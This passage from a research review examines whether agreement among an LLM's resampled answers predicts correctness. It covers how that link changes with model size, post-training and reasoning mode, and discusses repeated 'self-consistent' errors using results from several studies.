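| GPQA: GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| AIME: nano | 0.39 | 23% | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| AIME: mini | 0.46–0.58 | 24–36% | 0.52–0.59 | 0.83–0.87 |
| AIME: GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 | 0.74 |

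All the correlations are positive, so agreement was somewhat informative for every model on both exams. The correlation was strongest for mini, the middle model, and weaker for the smaller and larger models. On the questions that students gave to both mini and GPT-4.1, the correlation was lower for GPT-4.1 by 0.15 on GPQA (95% interval 0.03 to 0.27) and by 0.21 on AIME (0.12 to 0.32). Ding chose this comparison after seeing earlier analyses of the data, so the intervals are somewhat less convincing than they look.

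The two models had similar accuracy on GPQA, so difficulty can't easily explain the drop there. GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more often, with agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of results, but 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. For mini on the same questions, 62% of results reached that level, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

Nano's high-agreement answers were wrong 50% of the time, a higher rate than GPT-4.1's. But nano reached high agreement only half the time. Answers that were both wrong and highly consistent made up about 37% of GPT-4.1's GPQA results, compared with 25% of nano's and 22% of mini's. Ding also simulated the common money-saving practice of starting with a cheaper model and sending its low-agreement questions to a more expensive one. Even the best version was less accurate than using mini for every question.

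Many of these errors recurred when different students used different prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who used GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement, compared with 9% for nano. Some of these errors may come from faults in the exam, since Ding found a few questions that looked ambiguous or had doubtful answer keys. A test with shuffled options showed that part of the agreement on GPQA reflects the position of the options rather than their content.

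The experiment has serious limits. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which model versions they used or when. Ding reran the comparison in May 2026 with recorded versions and a fixed prompt, but on only 48 GPQA questions with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini (0.89 versus 0.82) and the same accuracy (48%). Its correlation was only slightly lower (0.35 versus 0.41), and the difference was not statistically significant. The rerun supports the claim that GPT-4.1 is more consistent without being more accurate, but adds little evidence that its agreement is a poorer guide to correctness.

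GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is well behind the current frontier. It also isn't typical of larger models, because it did no better than mini on these exams. The result shows that agreement can rise without accuracy, but it doesn't show that this usually happens as models grow.

Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples each and no control over temperature. The correlation was 0.29 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.44 for Claude Opus 4.7, so it was again highest for the middle tier. Opus had an average agreement of 0.94, but its majority answer was right on 58% of the questions, against 63% for Sonnet. That gap in accuracy is only two questions, and the 95% intervals for the correlations overlap (0.54 to 0.90 for Sonnet and 0.19 to 0.67 for Opus).

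The Claude models sometimes shared GPT-4.1's errors. When Haiku and GPT-4.1 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so in 10 of 14 cases. Comparing answers with a second company's model would not have exposed these matching errors.

### Which matters most: size, family or method?

Two of these studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same exam, with ten samples each time. Ding found a correlation of 0.74, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.9, while Pandey and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.68. Ding used 48 of the questions and asked for a direct answer. Pandey and colleagues used all 198 and asked the model to solve the problem and state its confidence. The gap between their results is wider than any change with model size in the tables above, and Ding's small set of questions is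 unlikely to account for all of it. Comparing a small model's AUROC in one paper with a large model's in another is therefore nearly useless for judging the effect of size.

Within a single study, the choice of method often matters more than the choice of model. The difference is largest in *HalluEntity*, where Yeh and colleagues had 17 other models process 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5. About 15% of the words and phrases in the biographies were false, and the study scored each one using methods based on token probabilities. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.78 depending on the method. Switching to a larger model in the same family usually added less than 0.01. The exception was Gemma 2, where one method gained 0.12 between 9B and 27B.

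This is only indirect evidence about output variance, because the models didn't answer any questions and the errors were GPT-3.5's. Even so, the lack of improvement is a little surprising, since a larger model should have learned more of the facts and should give false claims a lower probability. One reason may be that names are hard to predict whether or not they are correct. Yeh and colleagues found that the scores often flagged correct names as uncertain.

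Seifi and colleagues similarly conclude that method is the main influence on AUROC. They averaged three kinds of score for each of their twelve models, and the results ranged from 0.67 to 0.75. The averages for different methods varied more widely, from 0.59 to 0.74.

That conclusion depends on which methods are compared. The comparison includes several that don't measure output variance, such as asking the model for a percentage, or reading token entropy at a temperature so low that little entropy remains. The five scores that compare repeated answers average between 0.68 and 0.74. Kernel language entropy alone ranges from 0.68 to 0.77 across the twelve models, and from 0.68 to 0.81 across the six question sets. Once you have decided to resample, the questions matter most, then the model, then the exact formula.

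Family seems to matter more than size, though neither effect is large. The kernel language entropy figures range from 0.71 to 0.76 across the four families when averaged over sizes, but only from 0.73 to 0.75 across the three size groups when averaged over families. These averages hide the opposite trends in the two Qwen families. Families also differ in training data, design and post-training, and the study can't separate these effects. Among text models of 3B to 8B, Phillips and colleagues found a wider spread on trivia, from 0.75 to 0.88.

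Size has a clearer effect on how well a model rates its own answers. Seifi and colleagues showed each model its answer and asked whether it was true or false. The AUROC of this rating rose from 0.66 at 2B to 0.71 at 7B or 8B and 0.75 in the largest models. For Qwen3-VL 32B it was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for kernel language entropy. Pandey and colleagues found that the average AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.65 for Qwen3 4B to 0.84 for gpt-oss 120B, while the AUROC of semantic entropy rose by only about 0.03. Larger models can therefore contain more information about their errors even when repeated sampling reveals little more of it.

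The same ranking quality can also be more useful in a larger model. Seifi and colleagues measured the largest share of questions a system could answer with an error rate of at most 20%. With a perfect ranking, a model with accuracy a could answer a/0.8 of the questions, so a model that is right 60% of the time could answer 75%. With kernel language entropy, InternVL2 8B could answer 37% of the questions and InternVL2 26B 53%, although the larger model's AUROC was slightly lower (0.75 versus 0.77).

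## Which errors does variance miss, and does their share grow with model size?

Resampling can't flag a wrong answer that a model gives every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted these self-consistent errors in nine models from two families. On trivia questions, these errors made up a larger share of all errors at each larger model size, rising from about 5% in the smallest Llama model to 32% in the largest.

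### Counting the errors that repeat

When a model's greedy answer was wrong, Tan and colleagues drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer, and inconsistent if even one differed. They compared meanings with Kuhn and colleagues' entailment test. Llama 3.1 70B marked the answers against the reference, and a manual check of 300 marks found one mistake. They excluded refusals.

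All nine models were instruction-tuned. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and both mainly test factual recall. These are the counts for TriviaQA:

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
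| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models grow, while self-consistent errors stay level or increase, and they report the same pattern on SciQ. On TriviaQA, however, self-consistent errors rise steeply up to 7B or 8B and then fall, with the largest models making about a fifth (Llama) or a quarter (Qwen) fewer than the 7B and 8B models. Inconsistent errors fall by more than half between those sizes, so the self-consistent share keeps growing.

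The steep rise among small models probably occurs because a 1B model rarely puts enough probability on any answer, right or wrong, to repeat it 16 times. Refusals may also contribute, because a model that declines more questions has fewer chances to make an error. The two smallest Llama models also come from a different release than the larger two, so they differ in more than size.

The counts depend on the temperature too. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each token's probability before rescaling. If a model choosing between two one-token answers gives the wrong one 80% of the time at temperature 1, it gives that answer 94% of the time at 0.5. The chance that 15 samples all repeat the wrong answer rises from 3.5% to 40%. Many of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent would therefore show some variation at the higher temperature that Farquhar and colleagues used.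 More samples would also expose some of them, although the counts fell only slowly beyond about ten samples.

Mistakes in comparing meanings, by contrast, lower the measured share of self-consistent errors. If the entailment model wrongly separates just one of the 16 answers from the rest, a self-consistent error counts as inconsistent.

### How the mix of errors changes detection

To see how well existing methods detect each kind of error, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and subject. The wrong answers were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other, and both sets had the same number of right answers. The AUROCs of semantic entropy were:

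| Model | SciQ: self-consistent | SciQ: inconsistent | TriviaQA: self-consistent | TriviaQA: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The low scores follow almost entirely from the definition of the errors. If every wrong answer has zero entropy, no right answer can have less. AUROC compares each wrong answer with each right one, counting a tie as half a success and lower entropy for the wrong answer as a failure. It therefore equals half the share of right answers with zero entropy and can't exceed 0.5. By this formula, a score of 0.46 means that about 92% of the right answers also had zero entropy. Two scores are slightly above 0.5, perhaps because Tan and colleagues computed semantic entropy from ten samples instead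 of the 15 that defined the errors.

Methods that don't compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors, though the definition of these errors doesn't guarantee that result. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC of average token probability fell from 0.82 on inconsistent errors to 0.63 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC of a classifier trained on the model's activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79, though adding a second model's activations recovered some of the loss.

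A study that doesn't separate the two kinds of error reports a mixture of these scores. If w is the self-consistent share of errors, a randomly chosen error is self-consistent with probability w. Both kinds are compared with the same right answers, so

AUROC over all errors = w × (AUROC for self-consistent errors) + (1 − w) × (AUROC for inconsistent errors)

On SciQ, the method's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on inconsistent ones. Its overall AUROC would be 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were, even though it detects inconsistent errors equally well in both cases.

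If Llama 3.1 8B's TriviaQA scores (0.52 and 0.92) applied to all four Llama models, the same formula suggests that the growing share would lower the overall AUROC from 0.90 at 1B to 0.88 at 3B, 0.84 at 8B and 0.79 at 70B. This is a rough estimate, because Tan and colleagues didn't measure the two scores at the other sizes, where they may well differ. For example, a larger model's right answers probably vary less, which would make inconsistent errors easier to tell apart from them. That could offset some of the decline and may be one reason why Farquhar and colleagues found little change between 7B and 70B.

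A larger model can therefore make fewer errors overall while variance misses a larger share of them. A perfect variance filter would remove every inconsistent error and nothing else. Moving from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B cuts total TriviaQA errors by 47%, but it cuts the errors left after such a filter by only 21%. For Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, the reductions are 52% and 26%. Someone who already resamples answers and discards those that vary gains less from a larger model than the drop in total errors suggests.

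None of this means that a unanimous answer from a larger model is less trustworthy. That depends on how many right answers are unanimous as well, as in this invented example with 1,000 questions:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 150 |
| Wrong and unanimous | 50 | 45 |
| Right and unanimous | 250 | 700 |
| Share of errors that are unanimous | 10% | 30% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 17% | 6% |

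Variance misses a larger share of the large model's errors than of the small model's, yet the large model's unanimous answers are wrong about a third as often. Tan and colleagues report only counts of errors, so we can't tell from their data whether this pattern occurs in real models. It doesn't hold in Ding's GPQA results, where high-agreement answers were wrong more often for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1 mini.

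### Easy and hard questions differ

Hägele and colleagues provide a partial check on these findings because they split error into bias (the part that repeats) and scatter. They tested Qwen3 models of up to 32B parameters, with reasoning mode on, on 5,700 MMLU questions that mix recall and reasoning. They took 30 samples per question, three for each of ten randomly chosen sets of worked examples in the prompt, so both the prompt and the seed contributed to the variation.

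The questions were grouped by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning. As model size grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much faster on easy questions than on hard ones.

On easy questions, scatter made up a smaller share of the error in larger models, while the share that repeated grew. This agrees with Tan and colleagues. On the hardest questions, the scattered share stayed level or rose with size, although Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy. They reached the same conclusion on GPQA. Trivia questions need little reasoning, which may explain why they behave like the easy questions.

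The two studies measure different quantities, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether larger models make fewer repeated errors. Bias fell steadily with size in Qwen3, while the count of self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5 rose and then roughly levelled off. Bias also includes errors that a model repeats in most samples but not all, so it can fall while the number of fully repeated errors stays the same. The studies also differ in their subjects, prompts and use of reasoning. There is therefore good evidence that the share of repeated errors grows with model size on short factual questions, but this finding doesn't extend to hard exam questions.

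### When the favourite answer is wrong

Resampling can mislead even when a model doesn't repeat an error every time. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models at temperature 0.7 to compare the accuracy of a majority vote with that of a single answer, question by question.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
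| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised average accuracy slightly, because the gain on a question can be larger than the loss. Li and Long proved that a vote over many answers converges on the model's most probable answer. Let p be the probability that a single answer is right. If the most probable answer is wrong, voting lowers accuracy on that question by about p, which must be below 50 percentage points. If it is right, voting raises accuracy by about 1 − p, which can approach 75 points on a four-option question.

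Agreement among samples was a poor predictor of these losses. When at least three-quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half agreed. For Llama the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Only 35 questions reached the higher level of agreement for Llama, so the small reversal is not meaningful, but there is no sign of a useful link between agreement and accuracy.

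Bahuguna fixed the prediction in advance and confirmed the main result on 151 held-out questions. The experiment shows how badly agreement can fail as a sign of correctness for small models on GPQA, a hard exam whose wrong options are designed to be plausible. It can't show a trend with size because the models are all nearly the same size.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from a model's fixed preference for a particular wrong answer. They reanalysed Ding's GPT-4.1 data, in which different students drew separate sets of 50 samples for the same question. For each set with a wrong majority answer, they used the question's other sets to estimate the model's accuracy and its preferences among wrong answers. They then simulated 50 independent draws with those probabilities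 and measured agreement when the simulated majority was also wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report an index that divides agreement by the average probability of each wrong option. Converted back into plain agreement, their results for GPQA without step-by-step instructions are roughly:

| Model | Observed agreement on wrong majority answers | Simulated, wrong answers spread evenly | Simulated, fixed preference for each question |
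|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

So wrong majorities were more consistent in the more expensive models. A fixed preference reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA, including the tests with step-by-step instructions, but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The students used different prompts, and a model's favourite wrong answer may have changed with the prompt. A simulation that let preferences vary between sets produced more agreement than Zhang and colleagues observed on AIME, so changing preferences could explain the gap, but they couldn't test this directly.

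They also sampled five open-weight models from 9B to 122B with a single prompt. In that setting, the fixed preference for a particular wrong answer accounted for essentially all of the agreement on both exams. This is not very surprising, since answers drawn with the same prompt and different seeds are independent draws from one distribution. The result shows that no more complicated explanation is needed, such as errors spreading from one sample to the next, but it does not explain why the model prefers that wrong answer.

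### Repeated errors in diffusion models

Repeated errors also occur in models that don't write from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and fills in its tokens over many steps, in any order. In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, Amador Díaz López (2026) ran the base and instruction-tuned versions of two such models, Dream and LLaDA 8B, 20 times on each question. The 400 questions came from sets that test mathematics, logic and multiple-choice knowledge, and most required reasoning or a mix of reasoning and recall.

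All 20 answers were the same in 84% of the 1,600 pairs of model and question. Each 0.1 increase in agreement was associated with about 1.39 times the odds of a correct majority answer, after adjusting for differences between models and datasets.

Amador Díaz López classes 78 pairs as "stable-wrong", which is 13.4% of those with a wrong majority answer. All but one of the 78 were unanimous. The 13.4% figure greatly understates how many errors repeat, because the label also requires most of the answer to settle early in the filling-in process. About 582 pairs had a wrong majority answer in total. Only 256 pairs, right or wrong, had any variation, so at least 326 of the wrong pairs (56%) were unanimous. At least 24% of all unanimous answers were therefore wrong.

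These models are similar in size, so the result isn't evidence about scaling. It suggests that repeated errors aren't limited to models that choose one token after another.

### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

Models sometimes make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in factual recall, using TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, in both greedy and random samples, and then put a harmless passage before each question. In one version, the writer asks for help with a school project in a childlike tone. In another, a student called Alice asks her classmate Bob the questions, in text with a few spelling mistakes.

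The added text made the models get some of these questions wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the "certain" side.

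These errors recurred across the two passages more often than chance would predict, so they weren't just random results of an imperfect cut-off. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the sets of errors made with certainty under each passage overlapped by 27% when certainty was measured by first-token probability, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. With semantic entropy, the overlap was 17%, compared with 3% for random sets.

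There is little evidence on model size. Gemma 2 27B made its errors with about the same certainty as Gemma 2 9B, and sometimes slightly more. This is consistent with the share of low-variance errors growing with size, but it compares only two models. The 10% to 40% range also can't be compared with Tan and colleagues' shares, because Simhi and colleagues kept only questions that the model already answered correctly. The errors they studied would disappear if the added passage were removed, so rewording the prompt could expose them where resampling the same prompt would not.

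A model can also be highly certain of each answer it gives and still give different answers across samples. Bahuguna examined samples in which Qwen2.5 7B wrote out its reasoning and then chose a different letter from the majority. In these samples, the model typically favoured its chosen letter over the next option by odds of at least 780 million to one. The variation arose earlier, presumably in the reasoning, and the probability of the final letter barely reflected it.

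### What causes repeated errors?

One proposed cause of repeated errors is misinformation in the training text. Tan and colleagues report that a model asked for the lightest widely used structural metal repeatedly answered aluminium instead of magnesium, the reference answer, and that the same mistake appears on several websites. They attribute another error, confusing a full moon with a new moon, to the closeness of the two concepts. These are individual cases chosen after the fact. Without the training data, nobody can tell whether the websites caused the aluminium error or how many other errors have a similar origin.

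If widespread misconceptions caused most repeated errors, different models should often repeat the same ones, because their training texts overlap. Tan and colleagues checked how often other models made Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors, with the same wrong meaning and also in every sample:

| Other model | TriviaQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.6% | 28.7% |
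| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4% | 15.9% |

They take the low overlap as a sign that repeated errors are mostly specific to one model. But the test is strict. It doesn't count a second model that gives the same wrong answer in 14 of 15 samples, or one that learned both the misconception and the correct fact. For questions with thousands of possible answers, even a 5% overlap is far more than coincidence would produce. Shared misconceptions probably explain some repeated errors, but these figures can't show how many.

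Errors from different models overlap more in some other tests. In the diffusion study, 12 questions produced the same kind of stable error in at least two models. Bahuguna also cites a test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, where the two models shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Shared training text, misleading questions, or wrong reference answers could produce this pattern.

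Shared heuristics are another possible explanation. A model may follow a shortcut, such as choosing a particular option letter or the most familiar name. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each question's preferences with one average preference for the whole exam, the simulation produced far less agreement than they observed. On GPQA it did only slightly better than spreading wrong answers evenly. A general bias toward one letter therefore explains little, although a shortcut that points to different answers on different questions would still fit the results.

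The best-tested distinction is between errors a model makes because it lacks the fact and those it makes despite knowing it. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors of three models of 7B to 9B parameters into these two groups by whether the model consistently gave the right answer when asked directly. They then used steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations in a direction meant to favour correct answers. Steering can bring out a fact the model has stored, but it shouldn't be able to supply a missing one. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors made despite knowledge and less than 8% of the others.

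That difference supports separating the errors made despite knowledge from the others. Between 9% and 43% of the first group were high-certainty errors, so ignorance can't be the only cause of confident errors. But steering doesn't explain why a harmless change of prompt makes a model confidently wrong, and the experiment didn't trace the other errors to false statements in the training text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that text prediction inevitably produces some false statements when a model can't distinguish them from facts, and that common tests then reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. This explains why models guess, but it doesn't by itself explain why some guesses change with the seed and others never do. To test whether false training text causes the repeated errors, researchers would need to train otherwise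 identical models on text with and without a planted falsehood, then check whether the error repeats. Tan and colleagues call for controlled experiments of this kind but did not run any.

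## What do post-training and reasoning do to the link?

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors only in instruction-tuned models, so their figures can't show whether post-training helped cause the repetition. To test this, researchers would have to compare a model before and after post-training, or with its reasoning mode on and off.

### Calibration before post-training

The idea that post-training damages calibration dates from 2022 and 2023. *Mapping from Meaning* credits Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* with showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback can "collapse" a model's distribution of answers. Kadavath and colleagues were also among the first to find that base models' calibration on multiple-choice questions can improve with size. In that format the whole answer is a single token,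 so text prediction directly trains the answer's probability.

For free-text answers, calibration also requires that the model can predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone, a condition identified by Nakkiran and colleagues. They tested this on GSM8K by training a small add-on for each of five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model to produce the model's distribution of final answers without any working. The better the add-on did, the better calibrated the model was.

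This condition often fails when a model writes out its reasoning, because the model can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. When base models reasoned step by step on GSM8K, their majority answer was nearly always right, but agreement among their answers was well below 1, so agreement understated their accuracy.

Size made little difference to calibration when base models answered directly. Even models with fewer than 1B parameters were well calibrated on free-text questions, including the factual recall sets.

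### How rewards concentrate answers

Post-training usually has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model to predict text, using example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of answers that people or other models rated higher, relative to those they rated lower. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its own answers are good.

Text prediction and reward favour different distributions. Suppose that on a certain kind of question answer A is right 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the model can't tell these cases apart. Text prediction charges a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer, while a simple reward pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

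| Model's probabilities for A, B and C | Average penalty (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.85 | 0.59 |

Training on text prediction pushes the model toward the first row, and training on the reward pushes it toward the second. This shift raises agreement from 0.6 to 0.98 and makes a single sampled answer right more often, but the majority answer is still A and is still right only 60% of the time. Resampling then can't distinguish this question from one that the model gets right 98% of the time. Many training recipes limit the shift with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

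As expected, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral 7B model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO was much less so.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested the same sequence of models on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. All ten samples fell into one group on 0% of the questions for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4% after DPO. Calibration can therefore get much worse even when all ten samples rarely agree.

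The effect was much larger in Qwen3 14B, where the share rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the instruction-tuned one. The share was 5.5% for an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and only 0.5% for Tulu 3, a Llama 3.1 8B model with a different training recipe. Raising the temperature to 1.5 didn't remove the effect, as the share was still 38% in a run on all 790 questions.

Liu grouped answers by the pairs of neighbouring words they shared, so two answers with the same meaning but different wording could count as different. Base models tend to word their answers less uniformly, so some of the contrast may be only in wording. At temperature 1, all the answers fell into a single group for 40% of the 790 questions when grouped by word pairs, but for 79% when grouped by sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning).

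Post-training can also change which kind of variation remains. In *Mapping from Meaning*, rewording the prompt accounted for a larger share of total variation in the chat version of Llama 2 than in the base version. Sampling repeatedly from a single wording would miss the variation that rewording causes.

### Is the training method or the data responsible?

DPO isn't always the main cause of lost diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B, a model whose intermediate versions are public, through three training routes. They drew 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics to story writing, and measured the average distance between the answers' sentence embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

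| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, the stage that did little harm in Mistral. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data, because the Think examples came from only two other models. This is compatible with the account of calibration above. Text prediction fits a model to its training text, so if that text came from two models whose answers vary little, the new model's answers will probably vary little too.

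Lower diversity can come from making fewer errors. On GSM8K, the base model's greedy answer was right 56% of the time and the Think model's 93%, which means much of the lost variety was wrong answers. When the comparison included only correct responses, 38% of the drop in diversity remained on Python tasks and 83% on prompts with strict format rules. The embeddings also reflect differences in style and method, so these figures don't measure variance in final answers alone.

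Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that training a model on its own correct solutions makes it overconfident. Their results on competition mathematics support this mainly for Qwen3 4B, whose calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.27. For Qwen3 8B, it fell slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18. They measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was right, not by measuring agreement among its sampled answers. The 4B model's confidence became better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.68 to 0.77, so ranking can improve while calibration gets worse.

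Training could instead reward the link directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes adding to the usual reward for correct answers a second reward meant to make agreement among a model's samples track whether they are correct.

### Fewer routes to an answer

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards trains a model by rewarding it when software confirms its final answer, as it can in mathematics. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this training reduces variety in the steps a model takes or only in its wording. It compared models that had this training with distilled models, which had only learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Both kinds write out their reasoning.

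The researchers used about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME competition problems to build trees in which steps with the same meaning share a node. At each branch, they measured the entropy of a model's preference between two possible next steps, which is 0.69 for an even split and 0.33 for a 90–10 split. In all four pairs of models, the model trained with reinforcement learning had stronger preferences between steps with different meanings. In three pairs, this effect was clearly larger than the effect for rewordings of the same step.

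Saha and colleagues also sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 partial solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the share of continuations in the largest group by 3 percentage points for Qwen3 8B and 7 for Gemma 3 12B. The average number of groups fell by about 2 for Qwen and 8 for Gemma.

An experiment with mazes separates the benefit of reinforcement learning from its drawback. The Qwen3 8B model with reinforcement learning solved 13% of 500 mazes, and the distilled version solved 8%. When software blocked every move into a wall, the distilled version solved 63% and the model with reinforcement learning solved 39%. Reinforcement learning apparently taught the model to avoid illegal moves but also made it try fewer legal routes. It still became better at backing out of dead ends, and in mathematics it recovered more often from an irrelevant step inserted into its working.

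A model that follows fewer routes might reach the same wrong answer more often, but this experiment can't confirm that, because the trees contain only correct solutions and the sampling test compared continuations, not final answers.

### Reasoning on and off in one model

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in their training as well as in whether they reason. Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because a setting in the prompt switches reasoning on or off while the weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the wrong answers that Qwen3 8B and 32B gave with reasoning on and off. He also tested two Olmo 3 Think models and two Gemma 3 models.

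Counting each Qwen3 mode separately, there are eight model settings. Each answered 1,171 questions eight times at temperature 0.6, giving 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3. Three question sets test mathematical reasoning: MATH-500 and the American competitions AIME and AMC. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams that mix reasoning with recall. None of the five question sets tests factual recall alone.

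His main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If nₐ of a question's n wrong samples give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose the right answer is 7 and eight samples give 7, 7, 7, 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. The five wrong samples form ten pairs, and three of those pairs match (12 with 12), so the index is 0.3. If four of the five wrong samples had been 12, six pairs would match and the index would be 0.6.

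The index ignores right answers, so it differs from agreement. A question with six right samples and two identical wrong ones has an index of 1, though a majority vote would answer it correctly. Althoubi averaged the index over questions with at least two wrong samples. The table also gives the share of questions the model got mostly wrong (at most three of eight samples right). Each cell shows the figure with reasoning off, then on.

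| Question set | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

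Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. It also made the models more accurate, so the two modes had errors on different questions. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions with at least two errors in each mode. He dropped one of the ten comparisons, AMC at 32B, because only seven questions qualified. The index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.12.

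The main evidence is the consistent direction of the results, since many of them are individually uncertain. The 95% interval excludes zero in six of the ten original comparisons and three of the nine matched ones. The ten original comparisons also aren't independent, because they come from two models answering the same questions.

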